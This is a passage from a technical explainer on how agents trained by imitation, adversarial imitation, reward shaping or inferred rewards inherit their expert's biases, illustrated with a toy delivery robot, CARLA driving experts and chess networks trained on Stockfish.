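Their method, ADVISOR, short for adaptive insubordination, instead decides in every situation how much to imitate. It trains a second policy, the auxiliary policy, by imitation alone, using only what the learner can observe. Where the auxiliary policy reproduces the expert's action well, the learner imitates. Where it can't, the learner follows the reward. The loss in situation $s$ is

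$$w(s)\, L_{\text{imitation}}(s) + \big(1 - w(s)\big)\, L_{\text{reward}}(s), \qquad w(s) = e^{-\alpha\, d(s)},$$

where $d(s)$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the expert's action probabilities and those of the auxiliary policy, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the weight falls.

In the two-door delivery task, the auxiliary policy starts by giving each direction 50%, while the expert gives one direction 100%. The divergence is $\ln 2$, so the weight on imitation is $2^{-\alpha}$, or about 6% if $\alpha = 4$. The robot therefore learns mostly from the reward at this point, which lets it discover the board. Once it is walking down the correct corridor, the expert's next step is predictable, so the divergence is near zero and the weight on imitation returns to nearly 100%.

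Weihs and colleagues compared 15 training methods on 13 tasks: Poisoned Doors, the two-dimensional search task, eight small grid worlds with walls or rivers of lava, a task for several cooperating agents, and two navigation tasks in realistic 3D homes.

- On Poisoned Doors, methods based on ADVISOR reached the best possible average of 1. Pure imitation got −0.59, pure reinforcement learning got 0, and the usual combinations of the two got −0.17.
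- On one lava task with a maximum reward of 1, the ADVISOR methods averaged 0.80 and all the others averaged 0.
- When the task was to reach a given point in a 3D home, ADVISOR succeeded in 88.2% of attempts. Pure reinforcement learning succeeded in 79.0% and pure imitation in 76.7%.
- When the task was to find an object, ADVISOR succeeded in 29.9% of attempts, slightly less than pure reinforcement learning (31.6%) but far more than pure imitation (13.6%). It learned faster, with 22.7% against 11.1% for reinforcement learning after a tenth of the training.

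ADVISOR also helped in two grid-world tasks, one with lava and one with walls, where the expert gave random advice near the goal. In the lava task, ADVISOR averaged 0.94, compared with 0.02 for pure imitation. The auxiliary policy can't predict random advice, so ADVISOR puts less weight on imitation there and more on the reward.

For the same reason, ADVISOR offers little protection against a consistent error. The weight measures whether the learner can predict the expert's action, and a wrong action can be predictable. The program from the first section never enters a doorway, and a learner that imitates it picks up that rule easily, so the weight on imitation would stay near 1 even when the robot should use the side door. Weihs and colleagues don't test this case. Nearly all their experiments are about navigation, where shortest-path experts are easy to compute, and they leave other domains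 to future work.

### Setting a price on exploration

ADVISOR needs a reward from the task during training. Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, consider a learner that has only demonstrations and a simulator without rewards. Their example is a fruit-picking robot that learns from people. A person can feel whether a fruit is ripe, but the robot has no sense of touch. When it is unsure about a fruit, it should look at it from all sides, which people have no reason to do.

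In their higher-stakes problem, one of two doors hides gold worth 10 and the other hides a tiger worth −100. Listening at the doors reduces the reward by 1. If listening always reveals where the tiger is and later rewards count in full, a copy of an expert who knows where the gold is gets −45 on average, while an agent that listens first gets 9.

Their method has three stages.

1. The learner infers a reward function from the demonstrations. For each demonstration, it also estimates the hidden facts that the expert knew.
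2. The developer specifies which situations are for exploring and what it costs to be in them. The demonstrations contain no evidence about this cost, because the expert never explored.
3. The learner computes the policy with the best expected result given what it is still unsure about, so it gathers information as long as the information is worth the cost.

A reward function inferred from an expert's behavior can misrepresent the expert if the expert knew something the learner didn't. In one test, the expert usually had to pass through a place with a small penalty because the better path was closed. A learner that ignored whether the better path was open inferred a reward that drew it to the penalized place even when the better path was available.

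The result depends heavily on the penalty for exploring in the second stage. If the penalty is almost zero, the tiger agent listens many times before it opens a door, and if exploring is as rewarding as finding the gold, it never stops listening. If the penalty is too large, it guesses like the copy. In a larger grid world, Vuorio and colleagues found a middle range of penalties that worked about as well as a hand-written reward function. Without any such penalty, the agent initially chose a door at random.

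The missing knowledge therefore comes from the developer. In the experiments, the method also had an exact model for inferring the hidden facts and a known list of situations where exploring is allowed. Vuorio and colleagues describe both requirements as obstacles to using the method on harder problems.

### Changing the expert instead

Another approach is to restrict the expert's information so that the learner can follow it. Mammadov and colleagues do this for experts trained by reinforcement learning. They train two networks, called encoders, one for the expert's observations and one for the learner's, to produce matching descriptions of the same situation. These descriptions keep mainly the information available to both agents. The expert learns its policy from the descriptions alone, and the learner then uses the same policy with its own encoder. The researchers don't use the expert's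 reward to train the encoders, because this would push the expert's private information back into the descriptions. They report smaller imitation gaps than earlier methods in several simulated environments.

An expert with less information usually performs worse, so this approach only makes sense if its student performs better. Meher, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Racing the Clock* with robots that search simulated homes for all objects of one kind, such as chairs, within a limited number of steps. One expert knew where every object was and only had to plan a route. Another didn't know what was in rooms it hadn't entered, and chose where to search using patterns from other homes. They trained the same vision-and-language model on equal amounts of demonstration data from each expert and measured the percentage of objects found.

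| Steps allowed | Expert that knows all locations | Its student | Expert that has to search | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 91.3 | 28.3 | 45.7 | 31.6 |
| 400 | 99.8 | 45.0 | 91.6 | 58.0 |
| 800 | 100.0 | 58.6 | 97.1 | 64.5 |
| 2,000 | 100.0 | 65.5 | 98.0 | 72.7 |

The weaker expert's student did better at every limit. The students' averages are uncertain by about 7 points either way, so the 3-point difference at 150 steps is weak evidence, while the 13-point difference at 400 steps is more convincing.

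Meher and colleagues caution that the experts also moved differently while searching, and that one planned object by object while the other planned room by room. An expert that planned by rooms but knew their contents would help to separate these explanations. An expert can also have too little information. A third expert headed for unexplored space, and its student found fewer objects than the room-searching expert's student at every limit.

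### LEAD: a driving expert that sees less

The two experts are much closer in skill in *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, December 2025), a study in the driving simulator CARLA. The usual expert in CARLA is PDM-Lite, a hand-coded program that plans a detailed route on the map and predicts collisions from the exact positions and movements of all other road users. A student network learns to drive from cameras and other sensors by copying PDM-Lite. *LEAD* identifies three asymmetries between PDM-Lite and the student.

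- **Visibility.** The expert reacts to road users that the student can't see, such as a pedestrian hidden behind a vehicle. In the recordings, the car seems to brake for no reason.
- **Uncertainty.** The expert has exact speeds and accelerations, so it can pass safely through small gaps. A student that has to estimate them from its sensors can't safely do the same.
- **Intent.** The expert follows a detailed route, while the student receives a single target point somewhere ahead. That may not be enough to tell it about a lane change.

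The researchers rewrote PDM-Lite to reduce the first two asymmetries and called the new expert LEAD. It ignores road users and traffic lights outside the student's camera view, and accounts for weather and time of day when deciding what is visible. The student doesn't always see speed-limit signs, so LEAD matches the speed of nearby traffic if that is below the limit. It brakes for visible hazards nearby, even if an exact calculation predicts no collision. It also drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and leaves more room for oncoming cars when it turns across their path.

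The same student network was then trained on equal amounts of data from each expert. The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions, such as collisions and running red lights. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of about 2 km, and Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 m.

| | PDM-Lite | LEAD |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's driving score, Longest6 v2 | 73 | 73 |
| Expert's route completion, Longest6 v2 | 100% | 93% |
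| Expert's driving score, Bench2Drive | 97.0 | 96.8 |
| Expert's success rate, Bench2Drive | 92.3% | 96.6% |
| Student's driving score, Longest6 v2 | 22.5 | 34.1 |
| Student's driving score, Bench2Drive | 83.6 | 84.9 |

The two experts have practically equal driving scores, but on the long routes LEAD's student scores about 50% higher than the other student. The student scores are averages over three training runs, and the difference on the long routes is much larger than the variation between runs. On the short routes, the students differ by only 1.4 points. A long route gives the student more chances to make a serious mistake, and an infraction late in a short route lowers the score only a little.

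The experts still differ in how they drive. LEAD completes less of the long routes but has the same driving score, so it must commit fewer or less serious infractions. On the short routes, it more often finishes without an infraction. Part of the student's improvement may therefore come from copying a more careful driver rather than from being able to see what the driver reacts to. The comparison also changes visibility and uncertainty together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

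Nguyen and colleagues addressed intent by changing the student. The old network added the target point only in a small final stage, and tended to steer straight for it even if another car was in the way. Following the driving planner PlanT 2.0, they removed that stage and gave the network the target point earlier, together with its other information. This raised the score on the long routes from 34.1 to 40.7. Giving the student three points (the previous, current and next) raised it to 42.1. As a side effect, the car strayed from its route more often because it steered back towards the target less strongly.

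With more data, more sensors and a larger network, the best student scored 62 on the long routes and 95.2 on the short ones. It still trailed its expert, especially in success rate on the short routes (86.8% against 96.6%). On routes averaging over 12 km in a town that was not in its training data, it scored 4.0 on a distance-adjusted driving score, compared with 58.5 for PDM-Lite. Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to behaviour cloning itself, partly because small errors build up and the student never learns to return to its route.

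The researchers tested LEAD, the redesigned expert, only in simulation. Their tests on real driving data used the simulator's labels for what is in each scene, not LEAD's driving decisions. The changes to PDM-Lite also needed tuning specific to driving, and the researchers leave open whether the approach would work with learned experts or human drivers, or on real roads.

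## Scoring the learner with a hand-coded expert

A hand-coded expert can score the learner by comparing each action with its own choice, by rating the situation the learner has reached, or by taking over after the learner's move so that the developer can record how the round ends. The delivery program's comparisons and ratings both count against the side door, but the results of the rounds it finishes count in favour of it, so the errors a robot inherits depend heavily on which score the developer uses.

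### Rewards for agreeing with the expert

An agreement reward can be a bonus for matching the expert or a penalty for differing from it. If there is no other reward, the expert's own policy gets a perfect score by definition, so a policy that improves on the expert can't score higher. The best policy is therefore the same as in behaviour cloning. Unlike in behaviour cloning, the learner collects the reward in situations it reaches by itself, so, as with DAgger, it also learns what the expert would do after the learner's mistakes.

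A developer can soften this by adding the agreement reward to the task's own reward. Suppose each step still costs the delivery robot 1, and each step that differs from the program's choice costs an additional penalty $L$. In a blocked round the program waits in the store room. A robot that uses the side door differs from it three times, on the two steps up to the door and on the step into the doorway. From there on, the program would walk to the desk too. The door route costs $12 + 3L$ and waiting costs 60, so the door is worth taking only if

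$$12 + 3L < 60, \quad \text{that is,} \quad L < 16.$$

In general, an improvement that saves $\Delta$ steps and needs $k$ departures from the expert is worth making only if $L < \Delta / k$. Errors that waste few steps are therefore the hardest to remove. Suppose the program also wasted two steps on a detour in the open corridor that a single different turn would avoid. The robot would drop the detour only if $L$ were below 2. With $L = 10$, the best policy uses the door and keeps the detour. Rare blockages give the robot fewer chances to discover the door, but they don't change these thresholds, because the robot can see a blockage and choose separately for each kind of round.

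A bonus for agreement and a penalty for disagreement have different effects when rounds differ in length. If the robot gets a bonus $B$ for each step that agrees with the program, it earns the bonus 60 times by waiting and only 9 times by taking the door route. The return is $-60 + 60B$ for waiting and $-12 + 9B$ for the door route, so the door is better only if $B$ is below $48/51$, about 0.94. A bonus of 1 per step is therefore enough to keep the doorway rule, even though a penalty of 15 is not.

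Large bonuses also reward bad behaviour in rounds that the program handles perfectly. In an open corridor, the robot can take nine steps towards the desk and then step back and forward until time is nearly up. Each extra pair of steps subtracts 2 from the total reward and adds one bonus, so pacing raises the total whenever $B$ is above 2. The program delivers the parcel in 10 steps, whereas a robot that delivers at the last possible moment takes 60 and agrees with the program on 35 of them.

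A KL anchor (covered in a later section) also penalizes the learner for departing from the expert, but the penalty depends on how much their action probabilities differ.

### Classifiers that score resemblance

Adversarial imitation needs only recordings of the expert, whereas the rewards above need an expert that can be queried at any time. Its best-known version is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). A classifier learns to distinguish the expert's steps from the learner's by estimating the probability $D(s,a)$ that action $a$ in situation $s$ came from the expert. The learner uses reinforcement learning to raise this probability, then the classifier trains again on the learner's new behaviour, and the two steps repeat.

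If training succeeds completely, the learner reaches the same situations and takes the same actions as often as the expert, so the classifier can't tell them apart. The learner then makes the expert's errors too. The delivery program's recordings never show a robot entering a doorway, so the classifier soon learns to attribute any such step to the learner.

The formula that turns $D$ into a reward can add errors that the expert never made. One common choice is $-\log(1-D)$, which is never negative. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) points out that such a reward can't express that the agent should finish as quickly as possible.

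Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, work through an idealised case. The classifier pays a fixed amount for every expert action and nothing for any other. An agent follows the expert until one step before the goal, then alternates between a wrong action and a right one forever. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, the number that multiplies a reward for each step of delay. The looping agent collects at least as much as the expert if

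$$\gamma \ge 1 - \gamma^2,$$

which holds from about 0.618 upwards. In practice $\gamma$ is usually close to 1. The loop is the pacing robot again, and researchers call the problem survival bias.

The other common choice is $\log D$, which is never positive. It penalizes every step, so the agent tries to end the round by any means, a problem called termination bias. Before the classifier has learned anything, $D$ is 0.5 everywhere and the penalty for each step is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. If the delivery robot could also end a round by falling down a staircase four steps away, its total penalty would be 2.8 for the fall and 6.9 for a ten-step delivery.

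Jena and colleagues tested both rewards in small grid worlds. In the simplest ones, where a round could end only at the goal, agents with the negative reward learned the task even from a fake classifier that returned 0.5 for everything. These agents had no information from the expert, so success in such a task is poor evidence that imitation works. In worlds where a round could also end in lava or at the wrong door, the negative reward led to poor policies. The remedy from *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, which learns a separate reward for having reached the end, also failed there because it doesn't distinguish well between kinds of ending.

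They propose the reward $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which is positive for steps that look like the expert's and negative for the rest. Pacing then gains nothing, because the penalty for each step back cancels the reward for a step forward. They report better results than with the earlier rewards, particularly in tasks with several endings. But this change corrects only the errors that come from the formula. If an expert action earns 1 and any other action loses 1, waiting through a blocked round still earns 60, and the door route earns $9 - 3 = 6$.

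### Ratings as rewards

Now suppose the developer ignores what the delivery program does and uses only its author's opinion of doorways, as a penalty of 100 for each step the robot spends in one. In a blocked round, the total penalty is 112 for the door route and 60 for waiting, so the best policy is to wait. With a doorway penalty below 48, the door route would have been better.

Here the robot inherits errors in the rating, but not necessarily those in the program's behaviour. If the program took detours in the corridor, the doorway penalty would not stop the robot from taking a shorter path.

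Ratings often go wrong for a more basic reason, which is that an evaluation function's estimate already includes the value of everything expected to follow. If the developer gives the agent that estimate as a reward at every step, the agent is rewarded repeatedly for the same good prospect, and it may do better by staying where prospects are good than by acting on them.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched practitioners make this mistake. Thirty people with experience in reinforcement learning, more than half of them PhD students, had an hour to train an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The participants chose a reward for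 each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

Of the 30 submitted reward functions, 53% failed to make the intended behaviour optimal in every layout of the grid. Most worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% worked when they were in opposite corners. One participant chose these rewards:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

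These rewards rank the four states reasonably, but the best policy under them is to stay at the water and drink, because a hungry agent there collects 0.3 on most steps, while one that goes to eat may become thirsty far from the water. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants rated how good each state was, while only about 30% mentioned how the rewards would add up. 97% of participants added hints of this kind, although every algorithm on offer could learn from the plain score.

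Testing didn't reliably correct the rewards either. Of the 22 participants who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded another that did much better with at least one of three standard learning algorithms. In a separate experiment with 5,196 reward functions, the ranking under one discount factor hardly predicted the ranking under another (rank correlations of 0.04 to 0.12). So a bonus that worked for one learner may fail for another. The study covers one small task and a short session, so the percentages may not hold for professional projects, though most real tasks are harder to describe than this one.

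### Paying for changes in the rating

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to use a rating without changing which policy is best. The method is potential-based shaping. The developer gives each situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and pays the agent for the change in potential from one situation to the next:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

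Without discounting, the potentials of all situations between the first and the last cancel in the sum of rewards, so the total extra reward is the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. If the potential at the end is always zero, this total is the same for every policy.

Suppose the delivery robot's potential is −100 in a doorway and zero everywhere else. The robot loses 100 when it enters the doorway and regains 100 when it leaves, so the total penalty for the door route is 12 again. If a round runs out of time with the robot in the doorway, the 100 has to be returned then. The author's dislike of doorways, however strong, no longer affects the best policy.

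The doorway potential can still affect learning. The robot receives the penalty before the reward that offsets it, so the doorway looks terrible until the robot has gone through and learned from the result. Eric Wiewiora proved that for Q-learning, a method that stores an estimated return for each action in each situation, shaping has the same effect as starting with different estimates. A good potential can therefore greatly reduce the exploration needed, while the doorway potential would require more.

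*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result for policy-gradient methods, which adjust the action probabilities directly. Potential-based shaping leaves the average update unchanged and can make individual updates noisier, so even an excellent rating may help these methods very little when used as a potential.

The potential can depend on the situation but not on the action, so shaping doesn't make it safe to reward the learner for agreeing with an expert. Gupta and colleagues tested this in CartPole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, where the best return is 500. They gave the learner a bonus for agreeing with a known policy, which was either good or very poor.

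| How the bonus enters the reward | Agreeing with a good policy | Agreeing with a poor policy |
|---|---|---|
| Simply added | 498.9 | 9.0 |
| As a difference, in the style of shaping | 9.0 | 500 |
| With weights that the method learns (BARFI) | 487.2 | 475.5 |

When the researchers simply added the bonus, the learner did as well or as badly as the policy it was following. The difference form reversed this. A policy-gradient learner typically credits an action with the rewards from that step onwards. That total includes the current action's bonus with a minus sign but omits the matching plus term, which came one step earlier, so agreeing with the expert counts as a loss. This penalty hurts the learner when the expert is good and happens to help when the expert is bad.

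### Learning how far to trust a rating

The last row of the table is Gupta and colleagues' own method, BARFI. It builds the learner's reward from the task reward, the expert's bonus and a correction term, and learns how much weight to give each one in each situation. At the inner level of training, the agent learns a policy from the combined reward. At the outer level, the method adjusts the weights to improve that policy's score on the task reward alone. An extra term favours combinations that let the agent learn from rewards that come soon, because otherwise the method could ignore the expert.

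In one grid world, the agent got 100 for reaching the goal and a misleading 50 every time it entered the centre square. A learner trained on the plain sum of these rewards tends to circle the centre. BARFI learned to turn the bonus into a penalty. In MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, a bonus for speed helps only partly. A learner trained on the plain sum scored 0.63 and BARFI scored 0.90, where the best possible score was about 0.99.

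The task reward quickly reveals these experts' failures. A poor CartPole policy drops the pole within about nine steps, so every attempt provides evidence against it. The doorway penalty would be harder to unlearn. During BARFI's initial warm-up period, the agent collects data using the plain sum of rewards, and a robot that loses 100 points for every doorway learns to avoid them. Later rounds then contain little or no evidence that the penalty is a mistake. Such a method can correct a rating only where the agent still sometimes acts against it.

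### Letting the expert finish the round

The developer can also ignore the expert's opinions and look at its results. The learner takes one action, the expert takes over, and the score is the return of the whole attempt. Write $V_E(s)$ for the expert's average return from situation $s$, and $Q_E(s,a)$ for the average return if the learner takes action $a$ there and the expert does the rest. Suppose a policy $\pi$ always chooses an action that is at least as good, by this measure, as handing over to the expert immediately:

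$$Q_E(s, \pi(s)) \ge V_E(s) \quad \text{for every } s.$$

The policy improvement theorem then guarantees that $\pi$ does at least as well as the expert from every situation. By assumption, an agent that follows $\pi$ for one step and the expert afterwards does at least as well as the expert alone. The same assumption applies in the situation reached after that step, so following $\pi$ for two steps before switching to the expert is no worse than following it for one. The argument repeats until $\pi$ chooses every step of the round.

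The expert's performance is therefore a minimum for the learner here, rather than the maximum it would be under a pure agreement reward. The learner also inherits less of the expert's bias. If the delivery program made a two-step detour, the learner could try the better turn, let the program finish, and see a higher return because the delivery took two fewer steps.

This works for the doorway only when the robot is already close to it. Suppose the robot is in front of the side door after two steps of a blocked round. If it steps into the doorway, the program takes over and reaches the desk nine steps later. If it doesn't, the program waits for the remaining 58 steps. The program clearly gets better results when the robot steps into the doorway, even though the program wouldn't do so itself and its author is against using the door.

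In the store room, however, a single step doesn't help. If the robot moves towards the door and hands over to the program, the program stops and waits, and the round costs 60. Every other first step also results in a cost of 60, as do two steps towards the door. The robot finds the route that costs 12 only if it tries three steps before handing over.

With five actions there are $5^3 = 125$ sequences of three steps, which a simulator can easily try. If the door were ten steps away, there would be almost 10 million. The computation grows quickly with the number of steps, so a blind spot can survive because the expert needs help for too many steps in a row.

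Improving the policy repeatedly takes less computation. After one pass over all situations, the improved policy takes the robot through the door if the robot is already in front of it. A second pass, with this policy in place of the expert, adds the step before that, and after a third pass the robot sets off from the store room. But each pass has to include situations that the current policy never reaches, such as standing at the side door in a blocked round. The developer also needs to be able to run the expert from any situation, which usually requires a simulator.

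### Chess networks that learn from Stockfish

A chess engine can rarely search to the end of the game, so its scores combine search results with estimates from its evaluation function. The search corrects any mistake in those estimates that shows up within the moves it covers.

Until version 11, Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, evaluated positions with a handwritten formula. *Chess AI* (2021) lists piece position, piece activity and the phase of the game among the formula's factors. In 2020 the developers added a small neural network. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, they trained it on the evaluations of millions of positions after a search of moderate depth. The network learned to predict in one pass what the formula would return after such a search, and the engine could then search further from there. The training labels omit the formula's mistakes that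 the first search exposed, but still contain those it was too shallow to expose.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) removed search from the student entirely. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move, which produced about 15 billion scored moves. They converted each score into a percentage chance of winning, divided the range from 0 to 100% into 128 equal bins, and trained transformers to predict the right bin. During play, the network rates every legal move and the program picks the highest-rated one.

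| Player | Rating in a joint tournament | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Network with 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Network with 136 million parameters | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Network with 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per move (the teacher) | 2711 | 99.8% |

A 412-point rating gap means the largest network would score about 9% against its teacher. In fast games on Lichess, the network reached 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues write that the method is unlikely to do much better than its teacher. The training set-up gives no reason to expect otherwise, because it uses Stockfish's scores as labels and does not use game results.

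Scores made a better training signal than actions. A small network trained on the scores of all moves solved 83.3% of a set of puzzles, compared with 65.7% for one trained only on Stockfish's best move. A position has about 30 legal moves, so scoring all of them produces many more examples. A further test with equal amounts of data suggested that the extra examples accounted for most of the advantage.

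### Aimless play in won positions

Unlike Stockfish, the networks sometimes made aimless moves in completely won positions instead of finishing the game, and they occasionally drew or even lost. In one position, the smallest network chose a checkmate in five moves over one in three. A slower mate still wins, but the network has no memory of its plan and may switch to a different one on the next move. The longer the game lasts, the more chances it has to blunder.

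Ruoss and colleagues trace this to the labels. When Stockfish finds a forced mate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of an ordinary score. The researchers converted all of these to 100%, so mate in three and mate in thirty got the same label. Binning also makes any two moves above about 99.2%, where the top bin starts, look equally good. By their conversion formula, that threshold is a lead of roughly 13 pawns.

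This explanation is convincing because the network would need the lost information to choose the faster win. Stockfish had that information, so the error came from how the researchers turned its output into a training signal, not from Stockfish itself. A delivery robot would behave similarly if its reward counted only whether the parcel arrived within 60 steps.

As a remedy, they let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when both the network and Stockfish rated all five above 99%. The Lichess ratings therefore probably reflect some help from the teacher in positions that were already won.

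### A drawn position that Stockfish scored as won

A fortress is a position in which the weaker side can't win but the stronger side can't break through. Human players can often recognise one from its shape, but search has difficulty with it because nothing changes for a very long time. *Generalisation isn't actually that important*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that Stockfish keeps reporting a winning advantage until the search gets close enough to the fifty-move rule, which makes a game a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. The evidence that the position is a draw may therefore be a hundred half-moves away, compared with three steps for the delivery robot's side door.

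*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a computer chess game in which Leela Chess Zero built a fortress from a lost position. Stockfish scored the position +7, a lead of about seven pawns, after searching 11 billion positions. A score of +3 normally means a win more than 99% of the time, and Stockfish's score stayed above that for over 100 moves, but the game was a draw. Without any search, the paper's network CF-240M, trained on a Leela network's self-play games, rates a draw as the most likely result (76%) and gives a probability of 93% to the only move that holds the draw.

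They chose this position to illustrate a strength of their network, so it doesn't show how often Stockfish makes the mistake. The Spectator reports another case, from a game in April 2025. Stockfish rated its position as practically a certain win, but Leela then gave up its queen and left White's remaining pieces unable to break through. Stockfish still won the match.

The error may have lasted so long because it rarely hurts Stockfish's results. Every change to Stockfish has to pass a series of games between versions of the engine. According to the LessWrong post, fortress detection has not added enough strength in these games to justify the extra code.

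A network trained on Stockfish's scores could repeat the error. The formula that Ruoss and colleagues used converts a score of +7 into a label of about 93%. If Stockfish 16 rates such positions similarly in 50 milliseconds, their training data label drawn positions as nearly certain wins for White. The theory in the earlier sections suggests that the network would learn this error, since it is consistent and the positions have recognisable features.

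There seems to be no published test of whether a chess network inherits the biases and blind spots of the expert used to train it. Researchers have examined chess networks in other ways. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tested a 270-million-parameter network on unusual positions and on a variant with shuffled starting pieces. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) studied how the network of Ruoss and colleagues represents pinned pieces.

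A first test would take little work, because Ruoss and colleagues published their network. A researcher could collect known fortresses and compare the network's ratings with Stockfish's. High ratings alone wouldn't prove that the network inherited Stockfish's blind spot, because it may have seen too few fortresses in training. As with the delivery robot, the researcher would also have to train the same network again with a teacher that recognises fortresses.

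The source of Stockfish's training scores has also changed. For version 14, in 2021, the Stockfish team combined billions of positions evaluated by Leela with billions evaluated by Stockfish. Version 16.1, in 2024, removed the handwritten evaluation. For version 19, in 2026, the team rescored all of its hundreds of billions of training positions with a strong network from Leela, the engine that recognised the fortress in 2024.

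The Stockfish team also reports that version 18, released earlier in 2026, evaluates fortresses significantly better than before, but gives no figures. They credit changes to the search, which now adjusts evaluations using patterns found during the search. The +7 score therefore comes from an older version, and any network trained on that version's scores still reflects them.

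## Learning a reward from an expert: inferred goals, reward models and AI judges

Many tasks have no existing program like Stockfish to supply ratings, so developers estimate a reward from what an expert does or prefers, and then train the agent on that estimate. The expert's bias enters in this estimate. Training can then enlarge the bias, because the agent searches for the behavior that earns the most estimated reward, and a small systematic error can change which behavior that is.

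### How a missing case becomes a dislike

Most methods of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, allow for mistakes by assuming that an expert takes better actions more often. The usual formula, called Boltzmann rationality, is

$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\,b\,Q(s,a)},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward available after action $a$ in situation $s$, and $b$ measures how reliable the expert is. At $b = 0$ the expert acts at random, and at a very large $b$ it always takes the best action. Some methods apply the same formula to whole plans.

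Suppose a developer applies it to the delivery program, which waits for 60 steps in blocked rounds because its author ruled out doorways. The developer knows that each step costs 1 and wants to estimate a possible fine $c$ for entering a doorway. Waiting costs 60 and the door route costs $12 + c$, so

$$\frac{P(\text{wait})}{P(\text{door})} = e^{\,b\,(c - 48)}.$$

With $b = 0.1$, the program should wait in only 0.8% of blocked rounds if there is no fine, and in 99.5% if the fine is 100. In a thousand recorded rounds, about 20 are blocked, and the program waits in all of them. The probability of waiting every time is about 90% with the fine and about $10^{-42}$ without it. The method therefore infers that the program's reward includes a penalty for doorways, and a robot trained on this reward waits too.

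The formula treats mistakes as random, so it cannot represent a case that the author left out, and a mistake the expert makes every time looks like a preference.

Like copying at a low temperature, training on the estimated reward can turn a frequent error into one the agent always makes. If the program waited in 60% of blocked rounds, the best-fitting fine would be about 52, so the door route's total penalty would be 64 and the agent would always wait. If the program waited in 40% of them, the fine would be about 44 and the agent would always use the door.

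Unlike the program's rule, an inferred fine deters the robot only up to a point. If a round could last 200 steps, a robot with a fine of 100 would use the door and take a total penalty of 112, while the program would still wait.

The robot avoids the error if the developer allows only a penalty per step in the reward. When we compare the routes in this example, the penalty that best fits the thousand rounds is then about 0.6 per step. This is lower than the true penalty of 1, but any positive penalty makes the door better than waiting. The correction works because the developer assumed that doorways don't matter, which nobody could learn from the recordings.

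### Goals and biases can't be separated by behaviour alone

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this kind of assumption is unavoidable. They describe an expert as a reward plus a planner, which is the procedure, including all its biases, that turns the reward into behaviour. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward, because a planner may produce that behaviour whatever the reward is. Even a record of what the expert does in every situation therefore rules out no reward.

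One might reply that a learner should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. All of these explanations fit the delivery program:

- It wants quick deliveries, but its planning leaves out doorways.
- It plans perfectly and pays a large fine for entering a doorway.
- It wants nothing and follows fixed rules.
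- It receives a reward for each action it happens to take, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- It wants slow deliveries, but it plans so badly that it usually achieves the opposite.

Choosing the simplest explanation of an expert's behaviour favours explanations in which the expert follows fixed rules without a goal, or is rewarded for every action they take. It also can't distinguish an expert who wants quick deliveries from one who wants slow ones, because reversing both the reward and the planner barely lengthens the description. A capable agent trained on the reversed reward would delay every parcel.

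The result assumes a reasonable programming language, because one could design a language that makes any chosen explanation very short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation people would find sensible is more complex than the trivial ones. They conclude that a learner needs assumptions about what the expert wants or how rational it is. If the expert is hand-coded, a developer can at least read the code or ask its author. A human expert has no code to read, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people disagree about which choices are rational.

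### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a learner could work out the expert's biases from data if it had a little extra information. They simulated 12 demonstrators on random 14-by-14 grids. One was optimal, five had biases such as planning only a few steps ahead or underestimating the risk of slipping, and the other six were noisier versions of these.

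One learner was given the true reward for 7,000 of its 8,000 tasks, so it could learn how the demonstrator planned before inferring the other 1,000 rewards. A second learner was given no rewards. It started from the assumption that the demonstrator was nearly optimal, then adjusted its model of the planner and its estimate of the reward together. The researchers measured how much of the possible reward an agent would collect by planning with the inferred reward.

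| What the learner assumes or knows | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% |
| Demonstrator follows the Boltzmann formula | 79.7% |
| Bias learned, no known rewards | 86.4% |
| Bias learned, some known rewards | 89.5% |

Learning the expert's bias worked better on average than assuming the wrong one. When the learner without known rewards also did not initially assume that the expert was near-optimal, its score fell to 2.6%, as the impossibility result would suggest.

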